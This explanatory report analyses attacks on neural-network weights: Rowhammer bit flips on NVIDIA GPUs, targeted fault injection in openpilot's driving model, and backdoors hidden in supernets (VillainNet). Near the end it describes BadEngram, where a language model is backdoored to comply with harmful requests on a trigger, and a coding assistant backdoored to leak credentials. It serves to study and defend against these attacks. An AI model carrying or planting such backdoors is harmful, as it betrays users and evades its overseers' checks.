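n × (n − 1) / (2 × g)

A bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million groups. If GPUHammer's two flips per bank land at random, the chance that both fall in the same group is about 1 in 8.4 million. With the 14,311 flips per bank that GPUThor causes, about 12 pairs should share a group. Lin and colleagues found an average of 13 groups with two flips in each bank they tested, so chance alone roughly explains the result. Because the number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, an attack that causes ten times as many flips produces about a hundred times as many errors that ECC cannot repair.

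Those counts came from tests with ECC off. With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct. They also produced one triple flip, which ECC miscorrected by changing a fourth bit, as in the small code above.

The triple flip let the researchers take control of the host computer even with the IOMMU on. They could also exploit some of the detected errors, because the card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down its programs after such an error, but taking over the host this way required the IOMMU to be off. Finding suitable cells took about four days, after which the attack on the GPU's memory took less than two minutes.

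The GPUThor paper demonstrates the takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000. The other three cards in the study were rented in the cloud, and the researchers could not enable ECC on them. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, however, says the takeover worked with ECC on all four cards.

### Which cards resisted

| Memory | Cards on which researchers flipped bits | Cards on which they found no flips |
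|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A10, laptop RTX 3080, L4, L40, Ada-generation workstation cards |
| GDDR6X | | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | | A30, A100 |

Memory type alone does not explain which cards are vulnerable, since GDDR6 appears in both columns. The A10 and the laptop RTX 3080 also belong to the same GPU generation as the vulnerable cards. Their chips may have a different built-in protection, or they may need a different attack. Sims reports that GDDRHammer also affects Ada-generation cards, which conflicts with the negative results for GPUThor.

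HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* reports that cards with newer GDDR7 memory appear safe from the April attacks. GDDR7 and recent HBM have error correction inside the memory chips. This repairs single flips but can hide them from researchers, so a test that shows no flips doesn't prove that the cells are immune to them.

### What NVIDIA now advises

NVIDIA issued another security notice in August 2026. The company recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together and does not treat ECC alone as a complete defence, according to a bulletin by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computers for research. NVIDIA also advises operators to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets and to review who shares their GPUs.

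A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack in progress. But Lin and colleagues found that the card's error counter largely stops after a few thousand errors. The counter also records a wrongly repaired triple flip as an ordinary correction.

A driver update cannot remove the weakness from the memory chips. Future hardware could count how often each row opens and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip, or use a stronger error-correcting code that repairs several flips. The Next Web reports that the researchers will withhold their attack code until 15 November 2026.

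### What carries over to vehicles

None of these five attacks was tested on a vehicle computer. The researchers used workstation, desktop, laptop and data-centre GPUs, so the flip rates they measured may not hold in a car. The closest match is comma.ai's largest driving model, which runs on a desktop graphics card inside the car. Even there, the risk would depend on the particular card and its memory chips.

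Rowhammer can also flip bits in the low-power memory of embedded computers, which the CPU and GPU often share. *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020) found flips in LPDDR4 chips from every manufacturer tested, despite the chips' built-in error correction. Groups with two or three flips were much more common than in DDR3 or DDR4, partly because the correction had already repaired many single flips. *GPUHammer* also cites an earlier attack on phones in which the GPU flipped bits in memory it shared with the CPU. This shared memory makes a phone more similar to an embedded driving computer than a workstation card is, but the attack doesn't show that a car's computer is vulnerable.

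TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA's 2025 notice recommended ECC for the company's Jetson modules as well as its graphics cards. The Jetson recommendation was a precaution, since GPUHammer had not demonstrated an attack on those modules.

To assess a particular car, an engineer would need to know its memory type, whether ECC is on, whether any outside program can run on the same chips, and how the car reacts to an error that ECC cannot correct. Zhao and colleagues simulated double flips in openpilot because standard ECC does not correct them, and they let the car drive on with the altered weights. But ECC would normally detect a double flip, and a computer that reacted like the A6000 would then shut down the driving model within about 10 milliseconds, less than the time between two images from a camera that takes 20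 per second. The immediate danger would be the sudden loss of the driving model, so the car would need a backup that could slow it down or hand control to the driver.

### A shared server that guides many machines

An attacker may only need to rent time on a shared cloud GPU to tamper with a model running there, without first breaking into a driving computer. For example, if a company runs the navigation model for its warehouse robots on such a GPU, an attacker on the same card could corrupt the single copy that all the robots use. A bit flip in a car's memory affects only that car.

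The attacker would still have to run a program on the same physical card as the company's model, and the card's memory would have to be vulnerable. The company could keep other customers' programs off the card by renting all of it, but it would still have to keep out untrusted software, such as a downloaded package with hidden code.

ECC would make hidden tampering harder, but the attacker could still interrupt the service. Lin and colleagues caused about 23.5 unrepairable errors per day of hammering on the A6000, or one every 1.02 hours. Restarting a cloud computer takes about 0.3 hours, so an attacker who started again after every restart could keep the service down for this share of the time:

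0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 0.23

That amounts to about five and a half hours of interruptions a day, each lasting 18 minutes. Robots that only receive occasional route advice could wait or continue with their last instructions. Those that depend on the server for steering would need an onboard model that can at least bring them to a safe stop.

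## openpilot: what changed weights do to a simulated car

The Rowhammer experiments measured how flipped bits change the labels a network gives to images. In a moving car, a wrong output also changes where the car goes, so the next camera image is taken from a different position. The car may recover from a small error or drift further with every image. Researchers study this in closed-loop simulation, where the model's outputs steer a simulated car and the simulator generates the next camera image from the car's new position.

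Many researchers use openpilot because comma.ai publishes its code and weights. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that openpilot supports more than 300 car models and has over 10,000 users, who have driven more than 100 million miles with it. It keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong.

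In openpilot 0.8.9, a single network called Supercombo interprets the camera images. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts 6,472 numbers in its output. These describe the lane lines, the edges of the road, the vehicles ahead, the car's path and the car's own motion. All of them depend on the same early layers, so one changed weight there can distort several outputs.

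### Searching for the worst two bits

Zhao and colleagues at Louisiana State University developed STAFI (SpatioTemporal-Aware Fault Injection) to find out how much harm a few flipped bits in this network could do. Their stated concern is accidental flips, but an attacker would look for the same bits.

Nobody can try every combination. If two bits flip in the same 32-bit weight, there are 32 choices for the first and 31 for the second. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks Within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, counted 5,811,616 weights in Supercombo and calculated the number of double flips:

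5,811,616 × 32 × 31 = 5,765,123,072

This counts every pair twice, since flipping bits 3 and 7 has the same result as flipping bits 7 and 3. The true number is about 2.9 billion. Zhao and colleagues credit the same study with a figure of 53 billion, but that figure does not appear in the study and would require a network of about 53 million weights. Testing even 2.9 billion pairs would take one computer about 4,600 years, at 50 seconds per simulated drive.

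STAFI first narrows the search by scoring each weight. Schmedding and colleagues had used this score:

importance = (gradient × weight)²

The gradient measures how much the model's error changes when the weight changes slightly. If we treat the sum in the three-input neuron described earlier as the error, the gradient of each weight is the input it multiplies. The weights 0.75, −0.5 and 0.25 then score 0.36, 0.04 and 0.0025, so the first matters most.

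The score is reliable only for small changes, but flipping an exponent bit at least doubles or halves a weight. STAFI therefore takes the 100 highest-scoring weights and searches them for the bit flips that most disturb the car's planned driving. It searches separately for flips that make the car accelerate, steer left, steer right, or accelerate and steer at once.

Finally, STAFI waits for a dangerous traffic situation before it flips the bits. Zhou and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Zhao's, give an example of a rule for recognising one. Sudden acceleration is dangerous when the car is going faster than the vehicle ahead and its headway time, the distance to that vehicle divided by the car's own speed, is below a safe limit of two or three seconds. At 27 metres per second (60 mph) and a distance of 50 metres, the headway time is 1.9 seconds.

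### What happened in 400 drives

Zhao and colleagues ran 400 closed-loop simulations in four traffic scenarios, flipping two bits in each. They compared flips at a chosen moment with flips at a random one.

| Outcome | Random moment | Chosen moment |
|---|---|---|
| Car follows too closely | 31.00% | 42.25% |
| Car leaves its lane | 68.00% | 76.00% |
| Forward collision | 21.50% | 24.50% |
| Side collision | 59.00% | 61.00% |
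| Average time from flip to first hazard | 6.50 s | 3.64 s |
| Average time from flip to accident | 6.93 s | 5.10 s |

Each simulation ended at the first accident, so the two collision rates can be added together. In total, 85.5% of the drives ended in a crash when the moment was chosen, and 80.5% when it was random. Choosing the moment made hazards happen sooner but caused few extra crashes. However, the random moments all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was already going fast and had come closer to the vehicle ahead.

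The rates for the chosen moment are averages over five kinds of error, with 80 drives each:

| What the flips should make the car do | Forward collision | Side collision | Average time to accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 43.75% | 0% | 5.32 s |
| Steer left | 12.50% | 85.00% | 2.86 s |
| Steer right | 0% | 87.50% | 2.93 s |
| Accelerate and steer left | 41.25% | 57.50% | 7.32 s |
| Accelerate and steer right | 25.00% | 75.00% | 6.98 s |

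Steering errors were the most dangerous, and they left less than three seconds before the crash.

Random flips had almost no effect. Similarly, *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) reports that random changes to single weights disturbed the simulated car less than random changes to neurons. The paper attributes this to the immense number of weights in a network, not all of which are used to process an input. Cosmic radiation strikes at random, so the low rates are the ones that apply to it.

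### Where the factor of 29.56 comes from

Zhao and colleagues summarise their results by saying that STAFI found 29.56 times more hazard-causing faults than the strongest competing method. That method, which comes from Schmedding and colleagues, picks from the 20 highest-scoring weights and flips them at a random moment. Cars with these flips followed too closely in 3% of the drives and left their lane in 1%. The factor is a ratio of summed rates:

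(42.25 + 76.00) / (3.00 + 1.00) = 29.56

The numerator exceeds 100 because a car can follow too closely and leave its lane in the same drive. Following too closely became 14 times as common, and leaving the lane became 76 times as common. The second ratio has a very small denominator, because the car left its lane in only 1% of drives under the competing method, the same rate as with the undamaged model. If the competing method's rate had been 2%, the overall factor would have dropped to 23.7.

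The comparison also favours STAFI in two ways. Only STAFI selected when to flip bits, and without that advantage the factor is 24.75. The competing method flipped only sign bits, while STAFI could flip exponent bits too. The crash rates indicate the danger better than the factor does.

### Weaker results on a newer version

Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on openpilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. They ran two of the four scenarios, 20 times each. They searched only for flips that cause acceleration, so these results are best compared with the acceleration results for the older version.

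| Outcome | Version 0.8.9, four scenarios | Version 0.10.3, two scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Car follows too closely | 60.00% | 35.00% |
| Car leaves its lane | 32.50% | 50.00% |
| Forward collision | 43.75% | 27.50% |
| Side collision | 0% | 0% |

Forward collisions fell by more than a third with the newer model, but with 40 drives, chance could explain much of the difference. The newer model is still vulnerable to chosen bit flips, and these drives don't show whether the redesign made it safer. The study did not test the newer model for steering errors, the most dangerous kind in the older version.

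### What the simulation left out

Zhao and colleagues changed the weights in software, without using Rowhammer or breaking into a comma.ai device, so their results describe what a successful attack would do but not how hard it would be to carry out. Finding which bits to flip is the easy part because the weights are public. To flip them at a chosen moment, an attacker would need a program on the car's device that tracks surrounding traffic and keeps access to the model's memory until the right situation arises.

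Error-correcting memory would normally detect such double flips, but it would not help if someone replaced the stored weight file, because the memory would hold the new weights without any errors to detect.

Zhao and colleagues do not describe a simulated driver who could have braked or steered. They also do not mention the panda, a separate device that checks openpilot's commands before they reach the car. Zhou and colleagues used the same version of openpilot with the same simulator, CARLA, and report that the panda's checks are inactive in that set-up, so they had to write a virtual panda. Chen and colleagues did the same for another simulator, MetaDrive. Unless Zhao and colleagues added such a module without mentioning it, their simulated car lacked limits that apply in a real one.

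Crash rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Chen and colleagues' tests, openpilot crashed in 10 of 20 attack-free drives in which the vehicle ahead braked to a stop.

### Limits that the network cannot change

The panda connects openpilot's computer to the car's CAN bus and runs its own safety code. comma.ai explains in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that the panda forwards commands only while cruise control is on, and that pressing the brake pedal must always cancel this permission. The panda also rejects commands that are too strong. Zhou and colleagues give the limits as 2 metres per second squared for acceleration and 3.5 for braking.

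These limits apply whatever the weights are. comma.ai even writes that none of openpilot's "functional safety depends on the neural network". This assumes that an attentive driver can correct any error the panda lets through, and a few calculations show when that is realistic.

Suppose that altered weights make the car accelerate as hard as the panda allows, and that the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, the average that both Chen and Zhou assume. In that time, the car travels this much further than it would have at a steady speed:

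½ × 2 × 2.5² = 6.25 metres

If the car was following another at the same speed, 30 metres behind, almost 24 metres remain when the brakes come on. But if it was already closing on the other car at 20 mph, the gap shrinks by a further 22 metres, leaving little more than one. The limit therefore works well in steady traffic but poorly when the car is already closing on the one ahead, which is the kind of situation STAFI targets.

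Steering errors leave even less time. According to comma.ai's *Safety* page, the strongest permitted steering moves the car one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds. If the sideways acceleration is constant, the distance grows with the square of the time:

1 × (2.5 / 0.9)² ≈ 7.7 metres

That is about two lanes. Drivers would have to react much faster than average to stay in their own lane, which they might do if, for example, they already had their hands on the wheel and felt it turn.

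Chen and colleagues tested such protections in simulation with openpilot 0.9.7. They falsified the model's outputs directly instead of changing its weights, by amounts that earlier attacks had achieved with deceptive images. They made the vehicle ahead appear further away than it was, made the planned path curve slightly too much, or did both. Without protection, every drive ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each protection prevented, with 120 drives per result.

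| Protection | Wrong distance | Wrong curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and panda-style limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Emergency brake using the falsified distance | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency brake with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, limits and brake with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

The panda-style limits added little to what the driver achieved alone. When both outputs were wrong, the result with limits was much worse, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why. The falsified curve differed from the correct one by only 3%, too little for limits on command size to catch. Bit flips can cause larger errors, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of their flips produced commands outside the panda's range.

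An emergency brake with its own sensor was the only protection that prevented every accident of one kind. It works because it does not rely on the damaged network. Some cars lose their built-in emergency braking when openpilot is installed, so their owners may be giving up the best defence against a wrong distance estimate.

Of the protections, only a very alert driver prevented much more than half of the accidents caused by a wrong curve. When Chen and colleagues shortened the driver's reaction time from 2.5 seconds to 1 second, the driver alone prevented 77.5% of these accidents. At 3.5 seconds, the driver prevented 40%.

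An attacker can also plan around the protections. Zhou and colleagues altered the camera images as the car drove, keeping the changes small enough to escape notice. Their attack succeeded 82.6% of the time despite a simulated driver and safety features, while cruder attacks on the images all failed. Someone changing the weights could also aim for errors that stay within the limits, though nobody in these studies has tried it.

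### When openpilot hands control back

Schmedding and colleagues produced far fewer crashes in their experiments than STAFI did. They changed two bits of one weight in the stored model file before each drive, so the error was present from the start. They compared the effects of changing random weights with those of changing the highest-scoring ones.

| Result in openpilot | Random weights | Top 500 weights | Top 50 weights |
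|---|---|---|---|
| Car follows too closely | 2.0% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| Car leaves its lane by a dangerous amount | 0.6% | 8.8% | 16.3% |
| Collision with the vehicle ahead | 0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Other collision | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

One reason for the low crash rates is that openpilot detected some of the errors itself. When its planning software cannot find a workable path, it alerts the driver and hands back control. This happened in 19.8% of the drives with random changes but in only 4% of those with changes to the top 50 weights, even though these carefully chosen changes were more harmful.

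Schmedding and colleagues also tested Learning by Cheating, a research model that drives without human supervision and has no such alerts. Changing its top 50 weights caused accidents in 14% of the drives, and every dangerous lane departure ended in an accident. In one case, the model plotted five points for a left turn and misplaced one, so the car turned too wide and hit a wall.

Ranger, a protection tested on this model, records the normal range of the neurons' outputs and limits any value outside that range to its nearest edge. With errors in two of the earlier layers, Ranger reduced accidents from 100% of the drives to none. With errors in the two final layers, it made little or no difference, because a value at the edge of the normal range can still put the car in the wrong place.

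*A Deep Neural Network Attack Simulation against Data Storage of Autonomous Vehicles* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) examined three algorithms for recognising traffic signs and keeping a car in its lane. Flipping a single bit could reduce classification accuracy to below 10%. The damage depended on the bit's position, its layer and whether it changed from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Accuracy does not measure how a car would have moved, so this result is closer to the graphics card results than to those from closed-loop simulation.

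### What an attacker gains over steering directly

In openpilot, panda would apply the same limits to false steering commands as it does to the network's own, so changing the weights gives an attacker no more power over the car than sending false commands, which is simpler. An attacker would need some other reason to change the weights instead.

In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Costales, Mao and colleagues at Columbia University argued that the advantage of changing weights is stealth. They changed the weights of running models without altering the program or the stored file. They assumed that the attacker knew the weights and could run code on the computer, with administrator rights if necessary. An expert can eventually work out the purpose of ordinary malicious code, but may never learn what a few changed weights were for, even after finding them, because nobody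 can reliably infer a network's behaviour from its weights.

Zhao and colleagues found that some of their flips in the network's weights also delayed or suppressed the car's hazard warnings, because the warnings rely on the same damaged network. If an attacker instead sends false steering commands and leaves the network alone, the network still perceives the road correctly and the warnings can still sound. Zhou and colleagues expect safety systems or the driver to notice false commands sooner than false perception.

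But the flips in STAFI would not stay hidden for long. They have no trigger, so the car drives badly as soon as they take effect, and the driver will switch openpilot off unless the car crashes first. Costales and colleagues also claim that changing weights, unlike injecting code, cannot crash the system, but the planning failures in openpilot show that an arbitrary change can still be noticeable.

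A backdoor would be harder to notice. Costales and colleagues built one into a model with 2.1 million weights that predicts a steering angle from a road image. Their trigger was a small pattern covering 0.64% of the picture, and they wanted the model to respond with a sharp right turn of about 46 degrees. They retrained up to ten neighbouring weights in each of ten layers:

| Steering model | Correct on ordinary images | Right turn on images with the trigger |
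|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 98.05% | 33.16% |
| After changing up to 100 weights | 98.62% | 99.73% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look because the test accepted any angle within 30 degrees of the intended one. A car 30 degrees off would leave most roads, so 98.62% does not show that the altered model could drive. The researchers also used recorded images, so the model's errors never moved a car. Still, the experiment suggests that a backdoor can target a steering angle, not only an image label.

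Malicious software can also wait for a trigger, such as a place or a time. If the trigger is built into the weights instead, the car's camera picks it up, so the attacker needs neither a radio link to the car nor an extra program running on it.

Persistence works against stealth. A change to the stored file outlasts one in working memory, but it is also easier to find.

Zhou and colleagues note that malware delivered through a compromised update system could affect a whole fleet, whereas attacks over a wireless connection or with a physical object affect one vehicle. A tampered weight file could also spread through updates, but so could tampered driving software. An attacker would gain from tampering with the weights rather than the software only if the manufacturer checked its code more strictly than its models.

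Tampering with weights therefore makes the most sense for someone who cannot take over the driving computer, such as a Rowhammer attacker or a supplier of the model.

### Models that owners replace themselves

openpilot's users can replace the model without breaking into anything. In its explanation of the safety model, comma.ai invites them to "mess with models" as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. An owner could install a model from a stranger because it promises smoother driving. If it contained a backdoor, the owner would have done the attacker's work.

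comma.ai relies on the panda to contain the damage, but the panda's code is open to modification too. Its *Safety* page requires modified versions of openpilot to keep the driver monitoring and the checks on excessive steering or acceleration. Anyone who changes the safety code must also keep the full set of safety tests, and the changed code has to pass them. comma.ai bans developers who break these rules, along with their users, from its servers. sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, the policy of one such modified version, repeats the threat and forbids changes that would keep the brake pedal from cancelling openpilot's control of the car's speed.

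A ban doesn't stop a car from driving with altered safety code, and someone who hides a backdoor in a model has no reason to change that code. The rules protect the driver's ability to take over, but an owner can't tell from them whether a particular sign will later make a downloaded model behave differently than it did on the first test drive.

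## VillainNet: a backdoor planted before the model reaches the vehicle

A carmaker that builds on a stranger's model could put a whole fleet at risk, rather than the one car of an openpilot owner who installs such a model. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) showed how to hide a backdoor in a supernet, a kind of model that organisations often share. The backdoor is in the weights before any vehicle receives them, so the attacker doesn't need access to a car or its memory. The team, mostly from the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented the attack at the CCS security conference in Taipei in October 2025.

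### One set of weights, many networks

A large network usually reads road signs more accurately than a small one but takes longer over each image. Oygenblik and colleagues give the example of a car that adapts to the weather. In a storm, visibility is poor and the car drives slowly, so it can use a slower, more accurate network. On a clear day it drives faster and needs faster results. Keeping a separate network for each situation would use up memory, and loading a new one takes time.

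A supernet avoids this by keeping a single set of weights. The car's software uses a larger or smaller part of it, called a subnetwork. *SuperServe* (2023) lists three settings that define a subnetwork: how many layers run, what fraction of their width they use, and how much each layer expands the data passing through it.

The three-input neuron described earlier illustrates how subnetworks share weights. A full-width subnetwork uses all three weights and outputs 0.45, while a narrower one might use only the first two and output 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Changing the first weight from 0.75 to 1.5 raises these outputs to 1.05 and 1.0. This sharing makes it hard to alter one subnetwork without altering the others.

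Oygenblik and colleagues put the number of subnetworks at up to 10¹⁹, or ten quintillion. The figure comes from Once-for-All, the framework behind both supernets they attacked. In its standard version, the network has five blocks of two, three or four layers, and each layer can have one of three widths and one of three filter sizes, which makes nine variants:

(9² + 9³ + 9⁴)⁵ = 7,371⁵ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹

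Training a supernet often takes more than a thousand hours of GPU time, so companies and researchers pass finished ones on to each other.

### Confining the backdoor to one subnetwork

The attacker must be able to change the supernet or its training. They could work for the company that trains the supernet, break into that company's training servers, or publish a poisoned supernet for others to download. They also need to know the supernet's structure and the rule the vehicle uses to select a subnetwork. Oygenblik and colleagues assume that a skilled attacker can work out both by reverse engineering.

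The researchers prepared a set of pictures in which 10% carried a coloured square as the trigger and the label the attacker wanted. When they trained an already trained supernet further on this set, nearly every subnetwork acquired the backdoor, so a defender could have found it by testing almost any of them. Training only the target subnetwork helped little. Because the subnetworks share weights, the trigger still worked more than half the time in many of the others.

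VillainNet adds a counterweight. At each step, the target subnetwork learns to give the attacker's label to pictures with the square, while randomly chosen subnetworks learn to give the correct label to the same pictures. Training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

distance × (error of the other subnetwork) + 3 × (error of the target)

The distance, from 0 to 1, measures how much a subnetwork differs from the target. One version compares operations per image. Subnetworks in the smaller supernet need between 123 million and 445 million operations, a range of 322 million. If the attacker targets the largest, a medium subnetwork with 230 million operations is at a distance of (445 − 230) / 322 ≈ 0.67, and one with 302 million is at 0.44. The nearer subnetwork receives a weaker correction and may keep some of the backdoor.

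The attacker wants some of this spread, because a car would almost never select one exact subnetwork out of 10¹⁹. A backdoor that covers subnetworks of similar speed would be active in a type of situation, such as slow driving in bad weather. The other two versions of the distance, which compare the structure of the subnetworks and the weights they share, confine the backdoor more tightly.

### What the 99% success rate covers

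The team tested two supernets on the German traffic signs that Li and colleagues used for OneFlip and on CIFAR-10, a collection of images of everyday objects. The table shows how often the trigger worked on traffic signs in the smaller supernet, based on MobileNetV3.

| Subnetwork the attacker targeted | When the smallest runs | When the medium one runs | When the largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
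| Smallest | 75.0% | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Medium | 4.2% | 91.2% | 3.8% |
| Largest | 3.3% | 3.3% | 80.7% |

Even a supernet without a backdoor classified about 3.3% of the pictures with the square in the attacker's category, so the subnetworks outside the diagonal look almost normal. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 96% before the attack and between 94% and 96% after it.

The paper and the university quote a success rate of about 99%, which is closer to the best case than to the average. The paper tested 24 attacks, covering both supernets, both sets of pictures and six target subnetworks for each combination. Their success rates ranged from 75% to 99.9% and averaged 96%, and 12 of the attacks reached 99%.

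The backdoor also affected subnetworks other than the target. When the researchers attacked the medium subnetwork and then tested 1,000 others, the trigger worked 38% to 46% of the time in the worst affected one, depending on the type of distance. In one attack on the larger supernet, with everyday objects, it worked 72% of the time in the largest subnetwork, which was not the target.

### Where the factor of 66 comes from

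Oygenblik and colleagues estimated how hard the backdoor is to find by sampling 1,000 subnetworks after each of 12 attacks on the traffic-sign model. They counted a subnetwork as suspicious if its attack success rate was more than two standard deviations above the average of a clean supernet.

| Target | No distance | Operations | Structure | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10 | 44 | 6 | 13 |
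| Medium | 46 | 67 | 32 | 28 |
| Largest | 43 | 66 | 36 | 4 |

If 10 in 1,000 are suspicious, a defender who tests subnetworks at random needs 100 tests on average to hit one. The paper makes this calculation for each attack and averages the results:

(1,000/10 + 1,000/44 + … + 1,000/4) / 12 ≈ 66

The figure "66 times" compares the average number of tests needed with the single test that is enough for an ordinary backdoor. Two very well-hidden backdoors, which need 167 and 250 tests, raise that average. Half of the attacks need fewer than about 30 tests.

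Georgia Tech's news release restated this as 66 times more computing power and time "to verify the AI system is safe", but showing that a model has no backdoor takes more work than finding an existing one. If 4 in 1,000 subnetworks are suspicious, 250 random tests would miss all of them 37% of the time. A defender would need about 750 tests to reduce that to 5%.

The researchers also measured the success rates with images that contained the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. In one attack on the largest subnetwork, the trigger worked at most 8.5% of the time in any of the 1,000 subnetworks they sampled, yet 66 of them counted as suspicious. A program that has to infer the trigger from the weights could easily miss such a weak effect.

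A carmaker doesn't need to test subnetworks at random, because it knows how its cars select them. If a car only ever chooses among 20 of the quintillions of subnetworks, 20 tests cover everything that can run. The maker could fix that list before training, test each subnetwork on it with the best available backdoor scanner, and have the car refuse to run any others. It could also train its own supernet. At a rental price of, say, two dollars per GPU-hour, a thousand hours would cost about $2,000, although a full driving model would cost far more than a sign classifier.

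### No vehicle and no driving simulator

Oygenblik and colleagues ran all their experiments on a cluster of eight data-centre GPUs in about 100 hours. The networks classified stored images. The researchers chose which subnetwork to run, so no vehicle software switched networks in response to rain or speed, and no misclassification affected how a real or simulated car drove. The car in the storm is a hypothetical example. The researchers list the gap between abstract operations on a supernet and a real attack as a limitation, and claims about hijacked taxis go well beyond the evidence.

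The trigger was a plain square that the researchers inserted digitally. A square sticker would be easier to make than OneFlip's computed pattern, but they did not photograph one on a sign.

### How a digital signature exposes a changed file

A carmaker can sign the weights file so that the car can detect later changes, but cryptography can't undo a poisoned training run. To sign the file, the carmaker's computer calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every byte, and transforms it with a secret, or private, key to produce the signature. Before loading the file, the car recovers the hash from the signature using the carmaker's public key and compares it with a hash it calculates from the file.

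Take a file that contains only the three weights of the neuron, stored as the 8-bit numbers 96, −64 and 32. In memory, −64 looks like 192. A toy hash multiplies the bytes by 1, 2 and 3, adds them up and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

(96 + 2 × 192 + 3 × 32) mod 33 = 15

Let the private key be 7 and the public key 3. The maker signs by raising the hash to the power of 7, and the car checks by raising the signature to the power of 3:

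Maker: 15⁷ mod 33 = 27

Car: 27³ mod 33 = 15

If an attacker changes the first byte from 96 to 32, the weight drops from 0.75 to 0.25 and the neuron's output falls from 0.45 to 0.05.

| | Original file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 96, 192, 32 | 32, 192, 32 |
| Hash the car calculates | 15 | 17 |
| Signature supplied with the file | 27 | 27 |
| Hash the car recovers from the signature | 15 | 15 |
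| Result | Loads the weights | Refuses to load |

The altered file would need the signature 8, because 8³ mod 33 is 17. With numbers this small, anyone could find it by trial, but real keys have hundreds of digits.

The attacker could defeat the toy hash by also raising the second byte from 192 to 224, which would return the hash to 15 and make the old signature valid again. Engineers therefore use hash functions such as SHA-256, which has a 256-bit output and for which nobody has found two files with the same hash.

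The program that runs the check must itself be genuine, which is what secure boot is for.

### BadEngram and the need to sign every part

A signature protects only the data that go into the hash. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated why this matters for language models. Some recent models look up short sequences of words in a large table of learned values and mix the results into their calculations. An operator can store this table separately from the rest of the model and might guard it less carefully.

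The researchers worked with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters. They changed only the weights that control the mixing:

32.8 million / 176 billion ≈ 0.019%

After the change, a meaningless string of letters and digits acted as a trigger. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one standard test and 64.0% in another, but without it the model complied with at most 0.9%. It answered 84 of 100 harmless factual questions correctly, compared with 87 before the change.

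The 0.02% change covers about 33 million weights, as many as openpilot's entire standard model has, whereas OneFlip changes one. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* links the 0.02% to a controlled experiment, but the paper reports it for Qwen. In the controlled experiment, Fogel and colleagues changed about 273,000 weights of a 14.2-million-parameter model, or 1.9%, and the trigger worked 96.6% of the time.

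They also wrote a program that detects the tampering. The publisher signs a manifest listing the hash of every model file. The program checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and blocks the model from loading if a file is missing, added or altered. It accepted the original Qwen files and rejected the changed ones. Checking only the lookup table would have missed the attack, which left the table unchanged.

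Nobody has tried BadEngram on a driving model, but its lesson about what a manifest must cover also applies to cars. The manifest for a car's supernet should include the scales that 8-bit weights share and the rule for selecting subnetworks. If the weights were signed but the rule was not, someone who knew of a poisoned subnetwork could edit the rule so that the car always used that subnetwork.

### What a valid signature cannot show

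If an employee poisons a supernet in the way Oygenblik and colleagues describe and the carmaker then signs it, every car will calculate the same hash as the maker, the signature will verify, and the network will load. The check has worked correctly, because a signature shows only who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Fogel and colleagues state the same limit for their program, and add that the program cannot detect a compromised signing system or a change in memory after the check.

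Such poisoning can be cheap. Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in a language model with seven billion parameters. When the trigger appeared while the model was being used as a programming assistant, the model leaked a project's credentials.

To judge a model from elsewhere, a company needs to know its provenance, the documented history of where it came from and who has changed it. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance by Microsoft and NVIDIA in October 2026 on models whose weights anyone can download. According to Help Net Security, the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior". It argues that tests reveal how a model behaves but not what it is. It advises companies to use signatures to confirm that the file they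 received is the one its developer published, and to record a missing signature as an open risk.

VillainNet supports that order. A test finds the backdoor only if it runs the right subnetwork with the right trigger. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports on Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools the two companies released in December 2026, which has the same gap. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes OPAQUE's standard for tying weights to particular machines, whose public demonstration used synthetic evidence in place of real chips. Rules about where a model may run don't close the gap either, because a backdoored model would run on the approved machine like any other.

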